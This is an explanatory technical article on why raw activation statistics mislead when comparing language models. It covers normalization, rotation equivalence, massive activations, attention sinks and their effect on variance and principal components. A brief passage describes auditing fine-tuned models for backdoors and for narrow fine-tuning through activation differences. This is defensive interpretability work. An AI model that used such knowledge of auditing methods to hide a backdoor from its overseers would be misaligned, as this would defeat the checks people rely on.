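# Why raw activation statistics mislead when comparing language models

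## What does it mean to compare two language models by their activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Comparing two models by their activations means running both on the same text, recording these numbers, and summarizing how much they vary, how far apart the activations for two inputs are, or which directions the activations mostly occupy. Researchers do this to find out whether two models work alike inside, or what a round of extra training changed. The summaries take a few lines of code to compute, but it is much harder to know whether 0.8 in one model means the same as 0.8 in another, which depends on how the network produces the numbers.

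### From token to hidden state

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure outside the network, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the vector it looks up for a token is that token's first hidden state. Every layer then has one hidden state per token, always of the same width $d$, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each number in a hidden state is an activation. A channel, which papers also call a dimension or feature, is a fixed coordinate, such as the 1,415th number of every hidden state.

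A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the update of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Unrolled, the last hidden state is the first one plus everything that every layer has added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer subtracts it, so a single oversized contribution near the bottom of the stack can show up in the statistics of nearly every layer above. Massive activations, single values around 1,000 times the median or more, persist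 in just this way.

Blocks usually do not work on the raw sum. A normalization layer rescales the hidden state first, and two kinds are in common use. LayerNorm comes from *Layer Normalization* (2016):

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(h)+\varepsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mu(h)=\tfrac1d\sum_j h_j,\quad \sigma^2(h)=\tfrac1d\sum_j\bigl(h_j-\mu(h)\bigr)^2 .$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean contributes little, and dropped it:

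$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j h_j^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold one learned number per channel, $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose every $\gamma$ is 1, every $\beta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The toy hidden state (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5, so RMSNorm returns (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 1.75 and returns roughly (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98). Both outputs would be the same for (30, 40, 0, 0). The block that follows therefore doesn't receive the overall size of the hidden state, but a researcher who records the residual stream does.

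Language models differ in how and where they normalize activations. Most open-weight families released since 2023, including LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). GPT-2 and Pythia normalize before each block, whereas OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalize after it, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) does both. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore a sum of raw block outputs in some models and of normalized outputs in others.

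Some recent models do not have a single residual vector per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream of four parallel vectors per token, which the model mixes at every layer. To get a single hidden state from such a model, a researcher has to choose one vector, average the four, or concatenate them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly.

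### The data matrix

Researchers record the hidden states of one layer in a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row represents a token, or a whole prompt if the researcher keeps one vector per prompt (often the last token's hidden state). Each column is a channel. Almost every statistic in this field is a simple function of $X$. In the formulas below, $x$ and $y$ are two rows of $X$, and $X_c$ is $X$ after centring, which subtracts each column's mean from that column.

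| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of channel $j$ | $m_j=\frac1n\sum_i X_{ij}$ | the channel's typical value |
| Variance of channel $j$ | $\frac1n\sum_i (X_{ij}-m_j)^2$ | how much the channel moves between inputs |
| Covariance | $C=\frac1n X_c^{\top}X_c$ | which channels move together |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | $C\,v_k=\lambda_k v_k$ | directions $v_k$ of greatest spread, with variance $\lambda_k$ along each |
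| Singular values | $X_c=USV^{\top}$, so $\lambda_k=s_k^2/n$ | the same spread, computed from the matrix directly |
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-y_j)^2}$ | how far apart two hidden states lie |
| Cosine similarity | $\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$ | whether they point the same way, from −1 to 1 |

LayerNorm computes its mean along a row, over the channels of one token, while the mean in the table is computed down a column, over many tokens. A model full of LayerNorms can therefore still have channels whose column means are far from zero. Some papers report singular values of uncentred activations, the largest of which can mostly reflect how far the mean activation is from zero rather than how the activations vary around it.

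All the formulas from the variance down add up squares or products, so a channel whose values are 1,000 times larger than the others' counts a million times as much in a squared distance.

### Which models share coordinates

The simplest comparison is between two layers of one model. The layers share a width and a tokenizer. They also share coordinates, because every layer adds its output to the same sum, so channel 1,415 at layer 10 and channel 1,415 at layer 20 are the same entry in that sum at two stages of the computation.

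A base model and its fine-tuned version are nearly as close. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on more specific data, so the new model inherits the width, the depth, the coordinates and normally the tokenizer. It therefore makes sense to subtract one model's hidden states from the other's, token by token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaging the middle-layer difference at each of the first five tokens. Translated into words, the average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it produced "Culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. These were narrow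 fine-tunes, however, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so the method may show much less on a model that has gone through broad training.

Models that different teams train from scratch do not, by default, have the same number of channels, number of layers or tokenizer. Even the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, which come from one company and have the same vocabulary size, differ in shape. One has 4,096 channels and 43 layers, and the other has 7,168 channels and 61 layers, so one model's activation vector cannot be subtracted from the other's. If the tokenizers differ, the rows of the two activation matrices don't correspond either. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) uses the token strings that all its models share, and adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary cut that set from 3,471 strings to 152. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing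 with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They first had to match up stretches of text that the two tokenizers split differently. They then trained a separate map from each model into a common set of features instead of comparing channels.

Two models with the same architecture, tokenizer and training data, but different random starts, do not have matching channels, because the stream can be rotated without changing a model's output. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, with $QQ^{\top}=I$. Suppose we rotate the embedding vectors and everything the blocks add to the stream by $Q$, and put $Q^{\top}$ in front of every matrix that takes its input from the stream. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so RMSNorm (with $\gamma$ folded into the next matrix) divides by the same number as before, and $Q^{\top}$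 then undoes the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rotated network is equivalent to the original. LayerNorm treats one direction specially, the one in which all channels are equal, but the paper shows how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model first. Every such model therefore has infinitely many equivalents that give the same output for every prompt but have very different individual activations. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to remove outlying values before rounding the numbers to 4 bits.

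Real training runs do land in different rotations. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models and blended their weights. They measured the excess loss, which is how much worse the worst blend predicts text than the two originals would suggest. It was 4.35 when the models were blended unchanged, 1.58 when only reordering the channels was allowed first, and 0.41 when a full rotation was allowed. The difference between such models is thus largely a rotation of the stream, which reordering channels does not undo.

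Channels can still be meaningful within a model. Some channels in trained models are special, although in theory none should be. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Extreme channels are therefore a real product of training, but a rotation can move an extreme value to a different channel, or spread it over many, without changing any of the model's predictions.

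### Audits, probes and the test of comparability

Two uses of activations depend most on this. One is auditing, which means looking for inputs or models that behave abnormally. The auditor records hidden states on a reference set of ordinary inputs, then scores each new input by how unusual its hidden state is and flags those that score above a threshold. The score might be the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the reference mean in units of the reference data's spread. An audit can also target a whole model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the average difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. Even though the two models are closely related, one of the paper's readouts first rescales the difference to a multiple of the model's typical activation size.

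The other use is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden state. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ and labels the property as present if the result is positive. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples. People then say that one model "represents" truthfulness or sentiment better than another because its probe scores higher. In both uses, people are tempted to carry a threshold or a score from one model to the next as if it had a fixed unit.

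A statistic is comparable between models only if it stays the same under differences that do not affect what the models compute and changes under differences that do. These two requirements come from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), who call them specificity and sensitivity in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. To judge specificity, it helps to know how simple changes to the data matrix affect each statistic. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list which changes preserve distances and angles, and the other effects follow from the statistics' formulas.

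| Statistic | Rotate all hidden states | Multiply them by a constant | Add the same vector to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one channel | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Total variance | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Euclidean distance | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Cosine similarity | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

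As shown above, the rotation can leave the model's output unchanged, and so can the constant factor. If a model normalizes before each block, and the embeddings and everything the blocks add are multiplied by 3, the normalization layers cancel the 3 at every step (apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$). Euclidean distances triple and variances grow ninefold, but the model gives the same answers. Adding a vector usually does change the output, but in a model with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every activation doesn't. For example, the hidden states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to every activation turns them into (11, 9) and (9, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The output stays the same because LayerNorm subtracts the 10 again before each block.

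The share of variance on the first principal component stays the same under all three changes, but so would a constant. A useful statistic must also change when the activations differ in ways that matter. If one direction carries almost all the variance, the share stays near 1 whatever happens in the remaining directions, including the ones a probe would use. Klabunde and colleagues report a related objection to measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear map. When there are more channels than inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank data matrices as equivalent.

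The second half also requires deciding what counts as a difference in what models compute. Ding and colleagues used differences in ability. They collected networks that differ in a known way, such as layer depth or random initialization, and tested each one (by the accuracy of a probe, or of the whole model on unfamiliar data). They then checked whether distance measures gave larger distances to pairs with larger gaps in ability. The popular measures, including CKA, failed some of these checks, and on one set of models no measure did significantly better than chance. The choice of ability matters because two networks that differ only in their random initialization can seem interchangeable on familiar data and still differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. A distance between them may therefore be noise to someone who only needs the models to work on familiar data, but a correct warning to someone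 who will use them on unfamiliar data.

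## Which activations are extreme, and why do models produce them?

Hidden states contain two kinds of extreme value. A massive activation is an enormous value in one channel at one token, while the same channel is ordinary at almost every other token. An outlier dimension is a channel that stays large at many tokens. Either can dominate a statistic that adds up squares. They have partly different causes, and a change in training that removes one can leave the other in place. Papers often call both "outliers", so the definition a paper uses matters.

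### Definitions that can disagree

Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. Their main example was LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. Its largest activations were 2,622 and 1,547, in channels 1415 and 2533, while the median magnitude was 0.2. A short sentence produced roughly 40,000 activations at one layer, and at most four of them were massive.

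Sun and colleagues identified outlier dimensions using a rule from Dettmers and colleagues (2022). A channel qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 out of 100 texts. Sun and colleagues found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

Part of that result follows from the rule. Two massive activations in a text of 4,096 tokens cover 0.05% of the tokens, so their channel would have to be large at many other tokens to pass the 6% test. This does not happen in the LLaMA2 models, but *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in GPT-2 that are large at every position and most extreme at the first token. The separation in LLaMA2 may therefore not hold in every model.

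Another common rule flags any channel whose variance across tokens is at least five times the average channel's variance. This rule doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Suppose a channel reaches 2,622 at one token out of 4,096 and stays near zero at the rest. Its variance is about $2622^2/4096 \approx 1{,}700$, while an ordinary channel in LLaMA2-7B has a variance well below 1. A list of "outlier dimensions" from a variance rule may therefore reflect only one token per text.

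The thresholds for massive activations don't transfer well either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) notes that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so it tracks the ratio of the largest to the median magnitude instead. That ratio can also mislead. At one layer of a small model trained for the paper, it climbed steadily to about 400, even after the largest activation peaked around step 20,000 and began to shrink, because the median was shrinking faster.

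### Which channels and which tokens

Within one model, massive activations appear in the same few channels regardless of the text. Those channels differ between models, and even between training runs of the same design. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of the open model Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in the default run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default run, those three channels were the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so for the rest of training.

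The token that produces massive activations is far more predictable. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026; a different Sun) tested every vocabulary entry at position 0. Massive activations appeared for 99.65% of entries in Llama 2 7B and 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts that the training data hardly covered. Entries that produced massive activations at position 0 rarely did so at later positions.

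Sun and colleagues report that massive activations appear only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but also at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B. In Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, they also appear at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

### Large values that act as constants

To find out what massive activations do, Sun and colleagues overwrote them once, at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and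 accuracy was 68.94%.

If replacing an activation with the same fixed number on every input doesn't change the results, the model isn't using that activation to tell inputs apart. LLaMA2-7B needs the value, just as a linear layer $Wx+b$ needs its offset $b$, but the value carries almost no information about the text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation varied little relative to its size, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 (about 6% of the mean). That spread is still hundreds of times that of an ordinary activation (about 0.3), so some of the least informative activations also vary the most in absolute terms.

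Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on many more models. Replacing the values with their mean was harmless practically everywhere. Zeroing them was not always harmful:

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
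| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

So the constancy seems general, but only some models seem to depend on these values. Owen and colleagues found no reliable sign of which models collapse. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B belong to the same family, yet only one of them does.

### How an early layer produces them

Several papers from 2026 trace massive activations to one place in the early layers. This is the second layer's MLP in Llama 2 7B and the fourth layer's MLP in Llama 2 13B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one or two such blocks in each model they examined. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the massive activations stay almost unchanged in the residual stream. Near the output, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

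The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU returns roughly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and roughly 0 when $z$ is large and negative. Both factors can grow in proportion to the input, so their product can grow with the square of the input. Tripling an input that points in the right direction makes the output about nine times as large.

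The papers disagree about what the right direction is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU as if it returned its input unchanged. Each output channel $k$ is then a quadratic function of the input, and for the extreme channels a single term dominates:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 .$$

The extreme channels all have nearly the same direction $s$ and differ only in the factor $\lambda_k$. That would explain why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B fit this pattern, since the ratios of 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are both about 1.7.

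Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object that the simplification holds roughly for only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output at the first token was 0.97 in that model but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They instead trace the effect to a single input channel, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. At the first token of one test input, this channel had a value of 8.8 after normalization, while every other channel stayed below 2 in magnitude. The MLP turned this moderate input into activations of around 400.

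To test this, they fed the MLP random numbers with no relation to language. When they moved the largest number into channel 894, massive activations appeared in the output. When they moved it into channel 0 or 1742, none did. Their derivation shows why. Let the chosen channel $i$ have the value $x$. As $x$ grows, the output approaches

$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\begin{cases}W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

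where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$ scaled to length 1. For channel 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and that column already has the shape of the massive activations, with a few huge entries and small ones elsewhere. The pattern is thus in the weights, and the input only switches it on. The other five models each have a gating channel too, though in three of them the value must be strongly negative, and two or three columns share the work.

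Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute part of the effect to the normalization layer before the MLP. In Qwen3-4B, activations jump in size at layer 7, where RMSNorm gives the first token a much larger output than other tokens because that token's hidden state is concentrated in channels with large learned scales $\gamma$. They conclude that the MLP does most of the amplifying and RMSNorm regulates how much.

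These three accounts describe the same event if the direction $s$ lies mostly along one channel and that channel has a large $\gamma$. The claim that a single layer is responsible is hard to generalize. Owen and colleagues found that the largest activations in Falcon-2-11B build up in several steps, and they cite Phi-2 and OPT as models where the largest activations accumulate gradually.

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. For the first token, attention therefore reduces to a linear map that is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the first token triggers the block because training has shaped this map to push the token towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has nearly the same effect.

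### The link to attention sinks

An attention block contains many heads. For each token (the query), a head assigns weights to the tokens available to it (the keys) and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, even when none of the tokens is relevant. In that case, most of the weight in practice goes to one uninformative token, usually the first, which is called an attention sink. In GPT2-Medium the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to Kaul and colleagues.

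Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, and normalization connects them. For example, a hidden state might have 4,096 channels, two of which hold 2,622 and 1,547 while the rest are around 0.2. Its root mean square is about 48. RMSNorm (with every $\gamma$ at 1) turns the two large values into about 55 and 33, and the others into about 0.004. The attention block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token is, and computes almost the same key from it. Heads can learn to direct attention they don't need elsewhere to that key.

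The timing of massive activations is consistent with their contributing to attention sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and together with it in Llama. An intervention by Mao and colleagues also suggests that they contribute. Forcing channel 894 of the first token to a strongly negative value removed the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still high enough to count as a sink.

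Training experiments show that neither phenomenon requires the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one choice at a time. The sink ratio below measures how common sinks are.

| Version | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Second normalization layer after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
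| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each activation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention output multiplied by an input-dependent gate | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions far into a text | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

Adding a second normalization layer shrinks the largest activation to about a seventh of its size but hardly changes the sinks. Training only on late positions makes the largest activation ten times as big and removes most sinks. The last column matters most for comparing models, because the largest activation varies by a factor of about 250 between models that predict text almost equally well.

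One explanation for why training may favour such large values in the standard design involves gradients, which determine how each weight changes. A token that every later token attends to receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides the gradient at a token by that token's root mean square, so a large hidden state limits the total. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient grew as the root mean square shrank, and their product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The same was true for the massive channel. Removing it changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, so the effect depends on the size of the whole hidden state.

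The same paper links the size of massive activations to weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero. In the paper's small model, the peak of the massive activation scaled as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so cutting $\lambda$ to a quarter doubled the peak. This agrees in direction with the last row of the table. Part of the difference in size between two models can therefore come from a training setting chosen without regard to activations.

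### Why outlier dimensions form

Outlier dimensions need a further explanation, because they are large at tokens that are not sinks. Kaul and colleagues separated the two effects in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. They replaced softmax with "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than 1. A head can then attend to nothing, so it doesn't need a sink. This change reduced the largest activation at the first token from 7,018 to 1,134, but at the other tokens only from 1,015 to 968.

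Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit Puccetti and colleagues (2022) with linking outlier dimensions in older, BERT-sized models to how often tokens occur in the training data. Frequency might explain why some tokens get larger values than others, but not why those values are concentrated in single channels, since a direction spread over many channels could carry the same information.

One reason is the optimizer. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which singles out individual channels, as earlier work on privileged bases suggested. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights and favours no direction. Kaul and colleagues compared the two using kurtosis, which is high when a few channels in a hidden state are much larger in magnitude than the rest. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and can approach the number of channels when one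 dominates. Small GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and between 3 and 5 with SGD, although the SGD models needed eight times as much training.

They then built OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's step sizes but applies them in rotated coordinates. For each group of weights it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ once, multiplies every gradient $g$ by $Q$, computes Adam's step from $Qg$, and multiplies that step by $Q^{\top}$ before changing the weights. The step sizes no longer line up with the channels. Together with softmax-1, this almost eliminated extreme values in a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters:

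| | Adam and softmax | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis, first token | 1,657 | 3.1 |
| Kurtosis, other tokens | 352 | 3.0 |
| Largest activation, first token | 56,798 | 182 |
| Largest activation, other tokens | 7,051 | 132 |
| Perplexity | 13.4 | 13.3 |

This is strong evidence that models can predict text well without outlier dimensions, but weaker evidence that Adam alone causes them. In a smaller GPT-2, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 only when combined with softmax-1 and an RMSNorm with one learned scale for all channels. The kurtosis was 323 with ordinary softmax, and 381 with the usual separate scale per channel. Separate scales also treat each channel individually, so they may be a second way for training to favour particular channels. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 had no effect.

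### How model families differ

Whether a model shows massive activations can depend on how a researcher prepares the input. Many models are meant to receive a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker at position 0, but some researchers leave it out. Owen and colleagues found clear massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with the marker, but none without it. Two groups studying the same model could therefore report opposite results if only one included the marker.

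Gemma 3 has them either way, and they are unusually large. They can exceed about 65,500, the limit of the 16-bit number format float16, above which the computer records infinity. Owen and colleagues attribute this to the normalization layer after each block. Such a layer shrank the largest activations in the training experiment above, but it can also enlarge them, because it multiplies its output by learned scales $\gamma$ that have no upper limit. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, which also normalizes after each block. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, the tokens that carry massive activations include ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

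Many recent models mix two kinds of attention. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, whereas linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which is more efficient for long texts. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the largest activations in such models peak just before each full-attention layer. In one model, they traced a single value that layer 11 added to a token. Layer 12, a full-attention layer, used that token as an attention sink and then mostly cancelled the value.

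The values drop less between full-attention layers when those layers are closer together. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, the activation between two peaks averaged 18% of peak height with one full-attention layer in twelve, and 78% with one in three. Su and colleagues saw the same layout in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. In such models, two neighbouring layers can have very different variances just because one of them comes right before full attention.

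Some designs give each head an explicit alternative to the sink, which is meant to make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues added a learned key and value to every head of GPT-2, and no massive activations formed. Owen and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-2, but when they made the same change to a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512.

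Gates have worked more reliably. They multiply the output of attention by a factor that depends on the current hidden state, so a head's output can be reduced to almost nothing. In a Qwen model with a billion parameters, gating cut the largest activation from 17,536 to 378, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026). But gating does not always remove the attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment that placed the gate directly after the values instead. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

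A gated model can also keep the pattern at a smaller scale. When Su and colleagues trained hybrid models with gates on the full-attention layers, the peaks became much lower but stayed in the same places. The peaks also appear in the Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates.

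## What do extreme activations do to variance and principal components?

Massive activations are only a few entries in the data matrix, but they can account for nearly all of the sum of its squared entries. A statistic based on squares, such as variance, then describes almost only one token of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves how large this effect must be, given only the lengths of the hidden states and the angles between them.

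### A lower bound on the largest singular value

Let the rows $x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}$ of $X$ be the uncentred hidden states of one text at one layer, and suppose the row at position 0 contains massive activations (a spike, for short). Write $\theta_i$ for the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and let

$$M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2,\qquad R=\sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

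$M$ is the squared length of the spike and $R$ is the total for all other tokens. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the spike. The theorem says that the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;M+\alpha R .$$

The proof uses the fact that the largest singular value is the most that $X$ can stretch any vector of length 1, so $\sigma_1^2\ge\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ for every such $v$. When $v=x_0/\lVert x_0\rVert$, the direction of the spike, the first row contributes $M$ to $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ and every other row contributes $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The other rows' contributions add up to $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$.

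Dividing by the total squared size, $M+R$, gives a bound on the top singular share $p_1$, the fraction of that total which the largest singular value carries. With $c=M/R$,

$$p_1\;\ge\;p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

If $c$ is large, the share is close to 1 whatever directions the other tokens point in, even when $\alpha$ is 0. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ in the middle layers of real models.

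The same argument limits the entropy of the singular values, $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th one. Entropy is 0 when one direction carries everything and $\log r$ when $r$ directions carry equal shares. Once the top direction holds at least $p$, the entropy is highest if the remainder spreads evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, which gives

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

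### One model, two text lengths

LLaMA2-7B's two largest activations, 2,622 and 1,547, together give a spike with a squared length of about 9.27 million. If an ordinary token has a squared length of 650, which is a root-mean-square activation of about 0.4 per channel, then the ordinary tokens' total squared length, $R$, is 64,350 for 99 tokens and 2.66 million for 4,095.

Two common statistics turn the singular values into a count of directions. Effective rank is $e^H$, with $H$ in natural logarithms. The participation ratio is $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are squared singular values (or, on centred data, variances). Both equal $k$ when $k$ directions carry equal shares. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives these limits:

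| Text length | Top singular share, at least | Entropy, at most | Effective rank, at most | Participation ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.993 | 0.11 bits | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.78 | 3.4 bits | 10.9 | 1.7 |

The model is the same in both rows. A researcher who uses short prompts would conclude that its hidden states occupy a single direction, while one who uses long documents could report ten directions. The two counts also differ on the long text, because entropy gives much more weight to the thousands of small singular values than a sum of squares does.

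A text can contain a second spike. In LLaMA2-7B, it occurs at the first full stop or line break, which has the other two massive activations, 802 and 477. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spikes in this model point in almost the same direction, so the second one adds about 0.87 million to $\alpha R$ and raises the lower bound for the long text slightly, to 0.79. If several spikes pointed in different directions, their squared size would be divided among those directions instead of concentrated in one.

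### What centring removes

Centring, normally the first step of PCA, removes only part of a large vector that appears in some rows but not others. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the rows contain the same large vector $s$ on top of their ordinary content. The column means then contain $f s$, and centring reduces the vector's average squared contribution per row from $f\lVert s\rVert^2$ to $f(1-f)\lVert s\rVert^2$, a reduction by the fraction $f$.

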